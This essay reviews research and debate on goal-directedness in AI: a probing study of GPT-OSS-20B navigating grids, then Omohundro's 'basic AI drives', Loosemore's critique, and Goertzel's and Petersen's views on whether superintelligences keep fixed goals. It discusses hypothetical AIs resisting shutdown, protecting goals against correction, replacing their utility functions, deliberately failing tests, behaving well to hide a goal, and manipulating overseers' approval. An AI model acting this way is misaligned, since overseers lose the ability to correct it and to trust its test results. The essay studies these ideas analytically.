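An agent that takes a wrong turn may not be trying to reach its goal, or it may be mistaken about where the goal is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines tests of behaviour with an examination of a model's internal activity to tell these explanations apart. The model was GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small one whose weights OpenAI has published. It moved one square at a time through a grid with walls, towards a goal square, and could see the whole grid as text.

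The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from completely open to dense mazes. The researchers made ten grids for each of 30 combinations of size and density, and ran the model ten times on each. It chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. In open grids it made no mistakes, but in the densest mazes only 66.6% of its moves were optimal.

They then reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes leave the difficulty the same, but a model that had merely learned to favour one direction would do worse after them. None of them made a statistically significant difference to the results.

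When the researchers added a key to the grid, the model sometimes picked it up without needing it. If a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys help players progress in games. The result shows that something other than the assigned goal can influence a model's choices, though a tendency to pick up keys is hardly a goal in any strong sense.

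To look inside the model, the researchers used probes. A probe is a small, separate program that learns to recover a particular fact from a model's activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes text. The researchers used one probe to reconstruct the grid from activations recorded just before the model began its written reasoning. On 11 × 11 grids, it identified 75.7% of the squares correctly. The reconstructed map was blurred, especially around the walls, but even on the largest grids the probe's estimate of the goal's position was off by less than two squares on average.

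This let the researchers judge the model's moves against its own apparent picture of the grid. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. The researchers infer that many of the model's failures came from a poor map rather than from a lack of goal-directedness. A behavioural test without probing would count both kinds of failure against the model. Still, the model has only four possible moves, and often more than one is optimal, so some of the matches must be coincidences. Overall, its moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one, at about 87% against 82.5%.

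Another probe was used to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. After the model had reasoned, the probe got the next move right 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% before reasoning and 25% for random guessing. It got the first five moves all right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Guessing is an easy standard to beat, though, because a path through a grid often continues in the same direction. The model seems to have had some information about its later moves, but not a detailed plan.

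It is harder to show that the model uses the map to choose its moves. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of its activations with ones from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, either at the text describing the grid or immediately before the move. Replacing the activations for the grid text in every layer comes close to showing the model a different grid. Changing single layers at the points where the probes had read the map did not affect the model's moves. The study is fairly good evidence that the model represents its goal, but much weaker evidence that it uses that representation to plan.

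The researchers had first tried grids in which most squares stayed hidden until the agent came near. GPT-OSS-20B and the much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking both doubled back needlessly and walked towards dead ends they had already seen. They reasoned almost entirely about the next step and hardly ever about their earlier moves. The researchers suspect the models had not been trained on similar problems. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that newer models may explore much better.

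### Four systems compared

The different senses of goal-directedness give different verdicts on the same system.

| | A goal helps predict it | It applies its abilities to a given task | It represents a goal and plans | It has a lasting goal nobody gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Slightly | Yes, trivially | It stores a target but does not plan | No |
| Lift controller | Depends on the design | Yes, trivially | Only if it compares future waiting times | No |
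| Chess program | Yes | Yes, within its time limit | Yes | No |
| Language model | Often | To varying degrees | Some evidence | Unknown |

A thermostat uses its abilities fully only in the sense that it can't hold any back. A chess program is much the same, since it searches for as long as its settings allow. Effort becomes interesting in a language model because the model may measure a block only once when it could measure it ten times.

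A chess program is a clear case of planning. It has an explicit test for checkmate and compares positions several moves ahead, and a programmer can find the code for both. In a language model, researchers have to infer any such test or comparison from the activations. The chess program can be said to want to win only in the sense that its designers built it to select winning moves, and it does nothing to arrange further games.

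### Goals that nobody assigned

None of these methods can establish whether a language model has a lasting goal of its own. Everitt and colleagues measured effort towards the goal in the prompt and acknowledge that they did not test for any other. Arghal and colleagues knew where the goal was and trained their probes to find it. The method from MacDermott and colleagues can search for an unknown utility function, but somebody must first specify a range of candidates, and it has been demonstrated only in small experiments.

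Letting models choose their own goals isn't enough either. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with made-up words, GPT-5 repeated a goal 99% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 96%, compared with 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But GPT-5 was right 95% of the time during learning and only 25% of the time on later tests of a similar kind, whereas Gemini went from 59% to 96%. GPT-5 may simply have kept repeating something it could already do, which would not require strong attachment to a goal. Choosing goals was also part of the task, and persistence within one task does not show that a model would pursue the same goal in another.

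Better evidence would be an aim that a model pursued across unrelated tasks, without any suggestion from its instructions and at the expense of its assigned work. Many models begin each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so the aim would have to come from the weights or from notes that the harness carried over. Consistent preferences between outcomes would fit such an aim, but a model could express them without ever acting on them.

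Training could produce a lasting goal that no developer intended, so the absence of a goal from a model's instructions is weak evidence that it has none. Good behaviour may also be weak evidence, because a system could behave well to serve a hidden goal, as Bostrom's pi-calculating machine illustrates. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system might also deliberately fail a test to serve its goal. Keeping up either pretence would take considerable skill, so a reassuring test result is harder to interpret when the model is more capable.

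## The inference from today's software to a superintelligence bound to its goals

Programmers learn early that a computer follows a mistaken instruction as faithfully as a correct one. It is a short step from there to a superintelligence that pursues a mistaken goal just as faithfully. Spelled out, the inference has four premises:

1. Programs do what their code specifies, whether or not their makers meant it.
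2. A superintelligence will be a program.
3. More power will make it better at achieving its specified goal, but will not change the goal.
4. It will protect the goal when it modifies itself.

If all four are true, a superintelligence will be bound to whatever goal its makers wrote into it, mistakes included, and will resist attempts to correct it. Everyday experience supports the claim that programs follow their code. The claim about self-modification comes instead from Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which applies the economic theory of rational choice to machines.

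### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a Golem Genie that gives people fifty years to supply it with a consistent set of moral principles, which nobody can revise afterwards. If no one has a set ready by then, it will adopt the first logically coherent moral theory anyone gives it. The name comes from the golem of Jewish folklore, which in some stories follows instructions exactly, polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper.

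Muehlhauser and Helm expect that most instructions given to a machine of this kind would have bad results. A machine told to minimise human suffering would probably find a painless way to kill everyone. A machine told to satisfy human desires might rewire people to want only to lie quietly on the ground. That would be easier than building a world to suit their present desires, which are inconsistent and often conflict with other people's.

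Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm compare a superintelligence to a literal genie, one that recognises only precise specifications of rules and values. They expect a superintelligence to be literal because they regard common sense as a set of human psychological adaptations that a designed mind need not share. But a machine can be literal either because it does not know what people meant or because it knows and has no goal of acting on it. A machine able to rewire human desires would have to understand people extremely well, and one that badly misunderstood them would hardly become so powerful, as the critic Richard Loosemore argues. So the genie is only plausible if it knows what people meant. Conventional software, such as bordeebook's pricing program, is literal because it does not know, so its behaviour is little evidence of how a machine that knew and disregarded what people meant would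 behave.

### What the code of a trained model specifies

The claim that programs do what their code specifies fits bordeebook's program very well, because the rule in the code determined everything the program did. A computer running a language model also executes its code exactly, but most of that code specifies arithmetic on the model's weights, not what the model should achieve.

The premise is therefore ambiguous, because "what the code specifies" can mean either a series of calculations or a goal that the machine pursues exactly as somebody wrote it. All software carries out the calculations its code specifies, but it doesn't follow that any of it has a goal. Only some software pursues a written goal in this way, and it isn't obvious that language models do.

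The claim that a superintelligence will be a program has the same ambiguity. It presumably will be, in the sense that it will run on a computer. So would a detailed simulation of a human brain, but nobody would expect the simulated person to take every request literally just because the simulation runs on a computer. Muehlhauser and Helm set aside machines based on the human mind and consider only AI designed from scratch.

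A weaker version of the premise applies to trained models, since reinforcement learning favours whatever earns a high score, whether or not the developers wanted it. This may help explain why some models cheat on tests. But the training process is what is literal here, and the resulting model may not be. It might aim at high scores, have picked up habits that happened to score well, or have learned roughly what its developers intended. One would have to examine the model to find out which.

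### Human minds as programs

Participants in an online forum once argued about whether experience with programs settles the matter. They were discussing Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who doubted the "Scary Idea", his name for the claim that advanced AI would lead to disaster unless its makers got its goals exactly right. Goertzel accepted that an AI with random goals would be dangerous, but said he was not working on random AIs. One participant replied, half joking, that Goertzel was a programmer and should know how programs behave.

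Another participant, trying to reconstruct Goertzel's view without endorsing it, answered that human minds also look as if they are made of programs. The brain seems to be a collection of learning algorithms and specialised modules, which evolved largely to deal with rivals and allies. Someone who had seen only chimpanzees might have predicted that their more intelligent relatives would arrange marriages efficiently and settle disputes over rank through fights with rules, but probably not that some would become hermits, painters and composers. Perhaps any mind that learns in roughly this way can come to be driven by abstract ideas.

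A critic objected that the only evidence for this was that it had happened once. The reply, which its author called embarrassingly naive, was to apply Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened in s out of n trials, the rule gives the probability that it will happen in the next trial as

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

If an event has occurred in the only trial so far, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 2/3 that it will occur in the next. But the rule assumes that every underlying frequency was equally likely beforehand, and that the next trial is of the same kind as the last. The second assumption fails here because an AI comes from a different process than the one that produced human beings. Counting each person as a separate trial would not help, since all people share an ancestry and a basic brain design.

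A single example can refute a claim of impossibility. Humans show that a mind made of mechanical parts can take up pursuits one would not have predicted from the pressures that shaped it. They do not show how often this happens, or whether it would happen in a machine with a very different design.

Humans are also a doubtful example of minds abandoning a goal. Evolution favoured genes that left many copies, but our ancestors wanted food, sex and company, not to spread their genes. A composer who never has children has not overridden an instruction to reproduce, because she never had one. The human case is better evidence that a process that selects for one thing can produce minds that want something else. This makes it less likely that a trained superintelligence would be bound to the goal its developers had in mind, but it might be bound just as tightly to the goals it had instead.

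### More power and the same goal

Muehlhauser and Helm, like Bostrom, define intelligence narrowly, as the ability to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments. This definition almost guarantees that a machine's greater power will serve its existing goal, but it leaves open whether making the machine more powerful would change that goal.

Whether a superintelligence would be bound to its goals depends on its design. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) describes agents with a utility function for their preferences and a probability distribution for their beliefs, and emphasises that the two are quite separate. Such an agent can improve its beliefs without changing its preferences.

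A chess program comes close to this design. On a faster computer it wins more games, but its test for checkmate stays the same. Its fixed goal has not made it dangerous. In *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?*, a forum thread about Omohundro's paper, critics pointed out that no amount of computing power would make an existing chess program copy itself or gather resources, because it can't represent anything outside the board or modify itself. Omohundro's defenders answered that he meant systems with general intelligence. This is a fair reply, but it means the software with the most clearly fixed goals provides no examples of the behaviour he predicts.

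Nothing in a trained network keeps its knowledge separate from any goals it has. Developers make a model more capable partly by training it further, which changes the weights that both depend on. Its goals could therefore change along with its abilities without anyone, including the model, deciding to change them. Its goals are more likely to stay the same if it only gets more time to think after training, since its weights don't change then. Even so, longer reasoning might lead it to interpret the same goal differently.

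### Protecting the goal

Omohundro's paper is about drives, by which he means "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His main example is a robot built only to play good chess. He argues that if it were intelligent enough, it would try to improve itself and acquire resources, since both would help it win. It would also resist being switched off, because it couldn't win games while off.

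Omohundro (2009) argues for goal protection in much the same way as Bostrom. In *AGI-08 Talk*, he illustrates it with an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to adopt the goal of burning them. By its original standards, the agent's whole future would then be a disaster. Like Bostrom, he allows for a few exceptions. For example, an agent in a conflict might give itself a desire to take revenge even when doing so would harm it, and let its opponents know, to deter them.

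Suppose a chess machine expects to play ten more games and to win six. It could instead rewrite its utility function to give the maximum score of 1 for every game, whatever happens, and stop playing. The choice depends on which utility function it uses to compare the two futures:

| | Keep the goal and play | Rewrite the goal and stop playing |
|---|---|---|
| Valued by its present function | 6 | 0 |
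| Valued by the function it would then have | 6 | 10 |

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, describe a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in the interface through which it submits its moves. The bug lets it replace its utility function with a constant, after which it only has to make sure that nobody changes it back. The agent will make the replacement if it judges outcomes by the utility function it will have afterwards, but will keep playing chess if it judges them by its current one. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of modifying itself and judges them by its current utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent that judges by its current utility function will not choose to modify it.

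Intelligence alone does not ensure that an agent meets these conditions. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that some common kinds of reinforcement learner, such as model-free learners, violate them. A model-free learner learns which actions tend to lead to reward without predicting the futures they lead to, so it does not compare those futures by its current goal. The review adds the condition that the goal must not itself favour self-modification, and warns that a learned goal might.

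### A machine without a definite goal

These results all concern agents that already have a utility function. Omohundro recognised that people might instead leave a machine's first goals implicit in a complicated algorithm. He argued that any system with some ability to foresee the effects of its actions would realise that its later versions would modify themselves too. To make sure those modifications served its present goals, it would have to work out what those goals were and state them explicitly.

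The person who started the forum thread was not convinced, and argued that people might produce a capable machine without giving it any component that represents a goal. They might do this by simulated evolution, or by copying pieces of a human brain and experimenting with them. Such a machine would have no particular reason to stabilise its goals, and might keep acting semi-haphazardly however much computing power it acquired. Expecting it to search for its true goals could mean wrongly assuming that all intelligent systems share this human habit.

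Several people replied that a capable machine needs a model of the world, that the model will include the machine itself, and that the machine will therefore discover its own goals. But a machine can describe its tendencies accurately without having a reason to preserve them, just as a person can know that she procrastinates without having a reason to continue.

Others argued that competence in many fields is itself goal-directedness, since being competent means achieving goals. The thread's author imagined an agent that saves people on Mondays and kills them on Tuesdays, and is very good at both. One can still describe this agent as having a single goal, to maximise the total of Monday's rescues and Tuesday's killings. But as another participant had observed, one can also describe a leaf in the wind as optimising something, and a theory that fits any behaviour can't be used to predict what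 an agent will do.

A later discussion, *Early stage goal-directednesss*, gives a better reply. A system that takes on difficult tasks will often ask itself what its goal is and how to achieve it, because asking is useful. Its first answers may be confused, but if it keeps asking, it may gradually become clear about its goals, and may find that they conflict with what people want. This seems quite plausible for agents that reason in words. However, this is one route a system might take, and the discussion treats the outcome as depending partly on the route.

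The thread's author eventually concluded that a self-improving AI built from "shallow insights" would not necessarily reach a point where its values stop changing. He did not find this comforting, because a machine without stable values could still destroy humanity if it were good enough at something like nanotechnology.

Even a machine that freezes its goals may not freeze the ones it started with. Yudkowsky, whom the thread quotes, expected a machine's values to drift somewhat while it improved itself haphazardly, and expected the machine to freeze them only once it could improve itself reliably. It would then protect whatever values it had at that point. In that case the claim about goal protection would be true, but the superintelligence would not be bound to the goal in its original code.

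Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, separate a weak version of Omohundro's thesis from a strong one. They consider the weak version nearly certain: an AI of a generic design could develop his drives, since each step would help it achieve its goal. The strong version, that such an AI very likely would develop them, needs further assumptions. Many people show little interest in becoming more rational, and some turn down power and high-status careers. So a defender of the strong version has to hold either that AIs would have different motives from these people, or that these people would acquire the drives if they became superintelligent. Armstrong and colleagues think this may be right, but find no real evidence for it in Omohundro's paper.

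They also describe how caution about values could work against Omohundro's conclusion. An agent with a loose collection of values might hesitate to turn them into a utility function, because it could permanently lose any value it forgot to include. It would have more reason to wait the less it understood itself.

### A theory of agents

Omohundro does not infer the drives from how existing systems behaved, though some critics read him as generalising from them. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, reads him as claiming that AIs of the kind we already have are goal-seeking systems for which the end always justifies the means. This reading has some basis, because he says that his conclusions apply to neural networks, theorem provers and every other architecture discussed at the conference where he spoke, once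 they become powerful enough.

His 2007 talk begins with the worry that a self-improving machine might be completely unpredictable. To predict its behavior, he uses the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. He concedes this theory describes people badly. He expects it to describe advanced machines much better, because an agent whose choices fit no utility function can lose resources for nothing, and a machine able to redesign itself would have an incentive to prevent that.

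Omohundro recalls a bird that attacked its reflection in a shiny car bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. Evolution would eliminate this behaviour only if birds often met such bumpers. He argues that a self-improving machine would look for its own weaknesses, including ones that no situation had yet exposed.

He therefore agrees with people who expect a superintelligence to outgrow the failures of present machines. But unlike them, he thinks a machine that had removed its own irrationalities would pursue its goal more effectively and guard it more carefully. Erratic behaviour in today's systems does not refute this prediction, nor does literal behaviour support it. A stronger criticism would be that very capable systems need not resemble the agents in his theory.

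Muehlhauser and Helm also reason about a future design rather than from today's learning systems. The person who appealed to what programmers know did extrapolate from software, so that is the argument that depends on present computers being good evidence about a superintelligence.

### When present software is evidence

A property of today's machines is a good guide to later ones if its cause will still be present. The computers of the 1940s filled rooms and ran on electricity. They were large mostly because they used vacuum tubes, which engineers later replaced, but computers still need electricity. Someone in the 1940s who only counted examples would have been equally confident that both properties would last.

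Bayes' rule shows how much an observation should change our minds. Let H be the hypothesis that a superintelligence would be bound to its goals, and suppose for simplicity that the only alternative, A, is that it would hold them loosely. Then

probability of H after the observation = p × P(observation if H) / [p × P(observation if H) + (1 − p) × P(observation if A)]

where p is the probability of H beforehand. Suppose p is 0.5, and the observation is that ordinary software is brittle. People who accept H expect this, because they think programs follow their code whatever happens. People who accept A expect it too, because they think ordinary software has too little intelligence to do otherwise. If the observation has a probability of 0.95 under both hypotheses, the result is

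0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.5

The observation doesn't change the result, and neither would observing a thousand more brittle programs. If the probability under A were 0.90 instead, the result would be about 0.51.

An observation with a probability of 0.6 under H and 0.3 under A is much more informative, although it is less certain to occur under either:

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.67

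A second, independent observation of the same strength would raise the probability to 0.8. These figures are only illustrations, but they show that the strength of an observation as evidence depends on how differently the two hypotheses predict it, not on how familiar or striking it is.

The brittleness of conventional software is nearly uninformative. The decline of some kinds of brittleness in trained models is not much more informative, because Omohundro and his opponents both expect more capable machines to have fewer weaknesses. It would be more useful to know whether, as models become more capable, they hold more or less firmly to an instruction that plainly conflicts with what the user wanted. The hypotheses make different predictions about this, at least if greater intelligence causes the change. But developers also train models to respect users' intentions. If newer models took instructions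 less literally, that training might be the reason, and the result would then be nearly as likely under H as under A.

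## The argument that greater intelligence loosens the hold of fixed goals

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building superintelligent machines that would value human happiness. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied by imagining that developers train a neural network to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones, then give a superintelligence the goal of producing whatever the network classifies as a smiling face. If the network also classifies a tiny drawing of a smile that way, the machine may fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces. Hibbard answered in 2006 that such a machine would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face.

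Loosemore (2014) recounts this exchange in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, sides with Hibbard and develops his objection into a general argument. Other writers use quite different arguments but also conclude that a superintelligence would not remain bound to a crude goal just because somebody once gave it one.

### A picture and a person

Yudkowsky's machine has two ways of recognising faces, and Hibbard's objection would be decisive if it had only one. The machine's general knowledge improves as it becomes more intelligent, but the trained network that determines what counts as success does not change. The machine may be able to tell a molecular smiley face from a person, but the network gives both a high score, and the machine acts on the score.

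People do something similar when they work under a definition they did not write. An accountant knows that a field with three sheep in it is not a working farm. But if tax law treats it as one, she may advise a client who owns a field to buy three sheep so that it qualifies.

Yudkowsky thinks developers could easily miss the problem. While the machine is weak, it may have no way to produce smiles except by pleasing people, so it seems to work well. More training pictures might not help, because a million of them might not rule out a molecular smile. Even if the network accepted only real human faces, the machine would still have a reason to make as many smiling faces as the available matter allowed.

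A machine could therefore tell a picture from a person and still prefer the picture. But this only happens if somebody keeps a crude test unchanged and uses a far more intelligent machine to satisfy it. Hibbard later abandoned his 2001 proposal, according to a commenter on *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, the version of Loosemore's paper that he posted on an online forum.

### One goal or many weak constraints

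Loosemore believes these scenarios seem convincing only because people assume a particular design, which he calls Canonical Logical AI. In this design, basic elements stand for things in the world, and the machine combines them into statements that can be true to some degree. Fixed rules derive new statements from old ones. The machine's goals are also statements, and a separate component breaks them into subgoals and tries to maximize expected utility.

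He contrasts this with what he calls Swarm Relaxation Intelligence. Its individual elements need not stand for anything. They keep adjusting to one another to satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. A weak constraint counts for or against a conclusion, but other considerations can outweigh it. When you recognise a friend across a dark street, her height, walk and coat all help, but you could be wrong about any one of them and still recognise her. The machine's motives would come from the same process as its beliefs, so everything it knew about a plan could count for or against carrying it out.

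Loosemore expects such a machine to be more stable because no single statement of its goal could ruin everything. A simple calculation shows why this might be so. Suppose one machine relies on a single goal statement that has a 10% chance of approving a disastrous plan. Another goes by the majority of eleven considerations, each with the same 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least six of the eleven are wrong is

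Σ (from k = 6 to 11) C(11, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(11 − k) ≈ 0.0003

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k considerations out of eleven. The risk falls from one in ten to about three in ten thousand, and with thousands of considerations it would be practically zero.

This depends heavily on the errors being independent. If all eleven considerations came from the same misleading training examples, they might all be wrong together, and the risk could be as high as 10% again. Search adds to the risk, because a planner looks for plans that score well, and these include any plan that most of the considerations wrongly favor. KataGo's knowledge of Go is spread across a network, but an adversary that searched for a weakness found one.

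Loosemore also points out that nobody has built a logical AI with general intelligence, whereas there are about seven billion swarm relaxation intelligences, namely people. He acknowledges in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* that nobody had built a complete artificial swarm relaxation intelligence either. A commenter on the paper objected that some of the seven billion would kill you for inconveniencing them, or for fun, even though evolution has had a long time to weed out the worst designs. People are good evidence that minds of this kind can be flexible, but not that they are safe.

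### The Doctrine of Logical Infallibility

Loosemore's central claim is that a machine cannot be both superintelligent and rigid. He considers a nanny machine whose goal is to make people happy and which decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip. Its programmers tell it that they didn't mean this and that its reasoning must have gone wrong. The scenario requires the machine to reply that it doesn't care.

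But a superintelligence would know of many ways its reasoning could go wrong. Its abstract concepts have vague boundaries, and new information may overturn its beliefs. Its probabilities contain errors. Changes to its reasoning system may have had unexpected effects, and it has to stop every search at some point, perhaps too early. The nanny nevertheless behaves as if none of this could affect its conclusion about the drip. Loosemore calls this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. Under this doctrine, the machine may be only 90% confident of a conclusion, but once it has reached the conclusion, it never revises it in light of the wider context.

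Loosemore thinks that a superintelligence would notice the contradiction and redesign itself as a swarm relaxation intelligence, which would take as much context into account as possible. In the conference paper, he concludes that even the worst-designed logical AI will never become a monster like the nanny. In the forum version, he says more cautiously that the redesign would probably make the machine safer.

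Loosemore also suggests that programmers could include code to check the machine's plans against what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called a similar idea extremely good, but he warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why the machine would not have to check with them first. He accuses Yudkowsky of assuming that efficiency takes priority over every other instruction, when a designer could easily give it a low priority.

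They seem to have different instructions in mind. "Maximise the programmers' approval" gives the machine a reason to manufacture approval, whereas "Do nothing that the programmers have not approved" does not, so Loosemore is right that the order of the steps matters. But the machine still needs to know what counts as free approval. A commenter on *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* worried that the machine's concept of giving people a choice might match ours in many familiar cases but differ in important ones. Loosemore replied that a system of weak constraints would automatically count psychological manipulation as force, because it would connect manipulation with deception, deception with harm, and harm with unfriendliness.

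### Knowing without caring

The main reply to Loosemore is that an AI can understand what its designers meant without having a motive to do it. A commenter on *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* argued that the nanny listens to the programmers' protests and understands that they now regret its goal, but carries on because nothing in its goal refers to what they regret.

Another commenter suggested that the real assumption was "goal infallibility". The nanny could doubt any of its factual beliefs, including its belief that the drip will work. But if its goal is to make people's brain chemistry resemble a set of recorded examples, arguments about true happiness are irrelevant, because they contain no information about brain chemistry.

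A third commenter compared a wrong goal to a faulty arithmetic routine that programmers had built into a machine, which would use the same routine whenever it checked its sums. If anything, this comparison understates the difficulty. A machine with bad arithmetic could learn that something was wrong when bridges it had designed collapsed. A wrong goal need not cause any prediction to fail, so experience might never reveal it as a mistake by the machine's own standards.

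Defenders of Yudkowsky's view argue that telling the machine to do what people mean may not work, because somebody has to build this instruction into an early version that is not yet intelligent enough to interpret it correctly. The early version needs a working definition of what people mean, and its makers have to write that definition without the superintelligence's later understanding. If the definition is slightly wrong, the superintelligence that grows out of the early version will still follow it, even though it understands exactly what its makers got wrong.

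Loosemore replied that a machine prone to such blunders would presumably have made them throughout its development, and would have been too stupid ever to become superintelligent. His example was a robot gardener that sets out to pick strawberries and whose planning system concludes that it must use a flamethrower. The robot knows that the kitchen will receive charcoal and hears the people there protesting, but it goes ahead because its designers wired it to obey its planning system. Loosemore finds it ludicrous to attribute such behaviour to a superintelligence.

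Whether the flamethrower plan is ludicrous depends on the robot's goal. If the goal is to supply edible strawberries, the plan is bad by the robot's own standard, and Loosemore is right that a machine that planned this badly would not become very capable. But if the goal is only to separate strawberries from plants and deliver them to the kitchen, burnt strawberries count as a success. A robot with this goal might learn physics and programming as quickly as any other. Its developers might notice and correct the fault, but then the improvement would come from them, not from the robot's intelligence.

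The two sides also disagree about whether anybody holds the doctrine. In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, Loosemore recalls presenting his paper at a workshop where Omohundro readily agreed that the doctrine was implicit in the kinds of AI they were discussing. A commenter denied that Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser believe it. Both accounts could be accurate if Omohundro meant that his agents never question their utility functions, and the commenter meant that they can question everything else.

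The remaining disagreement is largely about design. Omohundro's agents keep their goals separate from their beliefs, whereas in Loosemore's swarm both come from the same network of constraints, so learning that people hate the drip could directly weaken the motive to install one. Loosemore expects such a machine to become self-stabilising beyond a certain point, because it would understand its limitations and try to correct them. But he told the forum that he had kept most of his design private, so outsiders could not check this.

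His claim that a rigid machine would redesign itself is harder to defend. According to Omohundro's argument for goal protection, the nanny has a reason to refuse any redesign that would lead to fewer drips. It might accept changes that made its reasoning more reliable, but these would help it install the drips.

### Competition between successors

Another argument is that attachment to a fixed goal could be a competitive disadvantage. In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) imagines a struggle for power among superintelligent systems. One system can build any successor it can think of, however different from itself, while its rival will build only successors that share its own utility function. Goertzel expects the first system to win because it has more options.

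Being free to change its goal gives a system more possible successors, but this helps only if keeping the goal would rule out the best designs. Suppose there are 100 possible designs, and each can be combined with any of ten goals. A system that can change its goal has 1,000 successors to choose from, and one that must keep its goal has only 100, but both can choose the most powerful design. The second system would fall behind if its goal did not fit that design, or if it spent a lot of effort proving that the goal would survive.

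Goertzel suggests that some types of intelligence may suit some goals better than others. He is unimpressed by Bostrom's claim that almost any combination is possible in principle, because the laws of thermodynamics also allow extremely improbable events. He thinks it more useful to ask which goals are likely in minds that people build, teach and interact with. This is a reasonable complaint about what the orthogonality thesis can establish, but it doesn't show that such minds would hold their goals loosely.

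The competitive argument has a more serious problem. Goertzel describes the winners as systems concerned simply with creating the most powerful successors they can. If generation after generation did this, they would pursue power very consistently, whatever else about them changed. Competition would have made their particular goals less fixed without making them less goal-directed. Goertzel does not consider such a simple contest very likely, and uses it mainly to challenge Omohundro's view that competition would favour systems that preserve themselves and their goals.

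If greater intelligence loosens the hold of fixed goals, it would do so for good goals as well as bad ones. Goertzel agrees with Bostrom and Yudkowsky that an AI with human-friendly goals would probably stop pursuing them eventually if it were free to modify itself. He differs mainly in doubting that this would lead to human extinction.

### Intelligence as a process that forms goals

A more radical approach is to deny that intelligence is essentially a means to goals. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) criticise the definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, which they take from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. The definition presupposes an agent that is already distinct from its surroundings and already has a goal. They argue that general intelligence starts earlier, with the formation of the problems to be solved. They don't think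 a universal goal would help, because any actions that served one part of it would frustrate another.

They use "open-ended intelligence" to mean the process by which agents form. Many interacting elements gradually organise themselves into something with a boundary, a way of making sense of its surroundings, and goals. In a comment that Goertzel quotes, Weinbaum says that competence and goals evolve together and determine each other, so nobody can seriously separate them. Goertzel compares this to a child's development. As a child grows, she becomes interested in different things, as well as getting better at obtaining what she wanted at the age of two. A machine that had to keep maximising its original goal could not develop like this.

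This is a plausible account of childhood, and it gives us a reason not to assume that a learning machine must have its final goals from the start. But goals that form gradually may still become fixed. A teenager may move from one enthusiasm to another and then devote the rest of her life to one cause. To show that a superintelligence would remain open to changing its goals, one would have to show that its goals would never stop changing, or that a mind whose goals had stopped changing could not be very capable.

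Goertzel, in *Open-Ended Motivations for AGIs, Humans and Beyond*, comes close to making it true by definition that greater intelligence loosens the hold of fixed goals. He describes an open-ended intelligence as one that maintains itself as an individual and also transforms itself into something beyond its present form. Such an intelligence, he argues, would not cover the universe with paperclips, because doing so would destroy it. He allows that a paperclip maximiser might be possible, but would classify it as a rogue physical process, more like an atom bomb than a general intelligence.

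However it is classified, a rogue process that could plan, invent things and outwit people could still do everything Bostrom fears. The two motives Goertzel describes are not especially reassuring either, because they resemble survival and self-improvement, which Bostrom expects agents with almost any goal to seek. Goertzel adds that an observer can often work out afterwards what goals such a system was pursuing, but generally cannot predict what its goals will be after it has transformed itself. An open-ended superintelligence might therefore be less rigid than a paperclip maximiser but harder to prepare for.

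### Goals that a machine must learn

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion, largely from premises that Bostrom accepts. He first points out that the instruction to maximise paperclips specifies very little. It is unclear whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips in a computer simulation, or paperclips that can never hold paper because the machine has turned all the paper into paperclips. Programmers could not settle every such question in advance, so a machine with a complex goal would have to learn what its goal was.

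Petersen sees a difficulty here, which he traces to David Hume. Learning requires a standard of correctness. If the machine corrects its goal by some further standard, that standard seems to be its real final goal. If it has no such standard, changing the goal is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing.

His solution is to use coherence as the standard. The machine would adjust its goals and beliefs until they fitted together, and it could revise any of them. For example, it would need to revise a goal that both required and prohibited very small paperclips. Petersen thinks people reason in much the same way when they work out what they really want. When Scrooge comes to prefer good cheer to money, we think his values have changed for the better. One could say instead that he always wanted happiness and has found a better way to get it, but such a vague goal would have given him little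 guidance.

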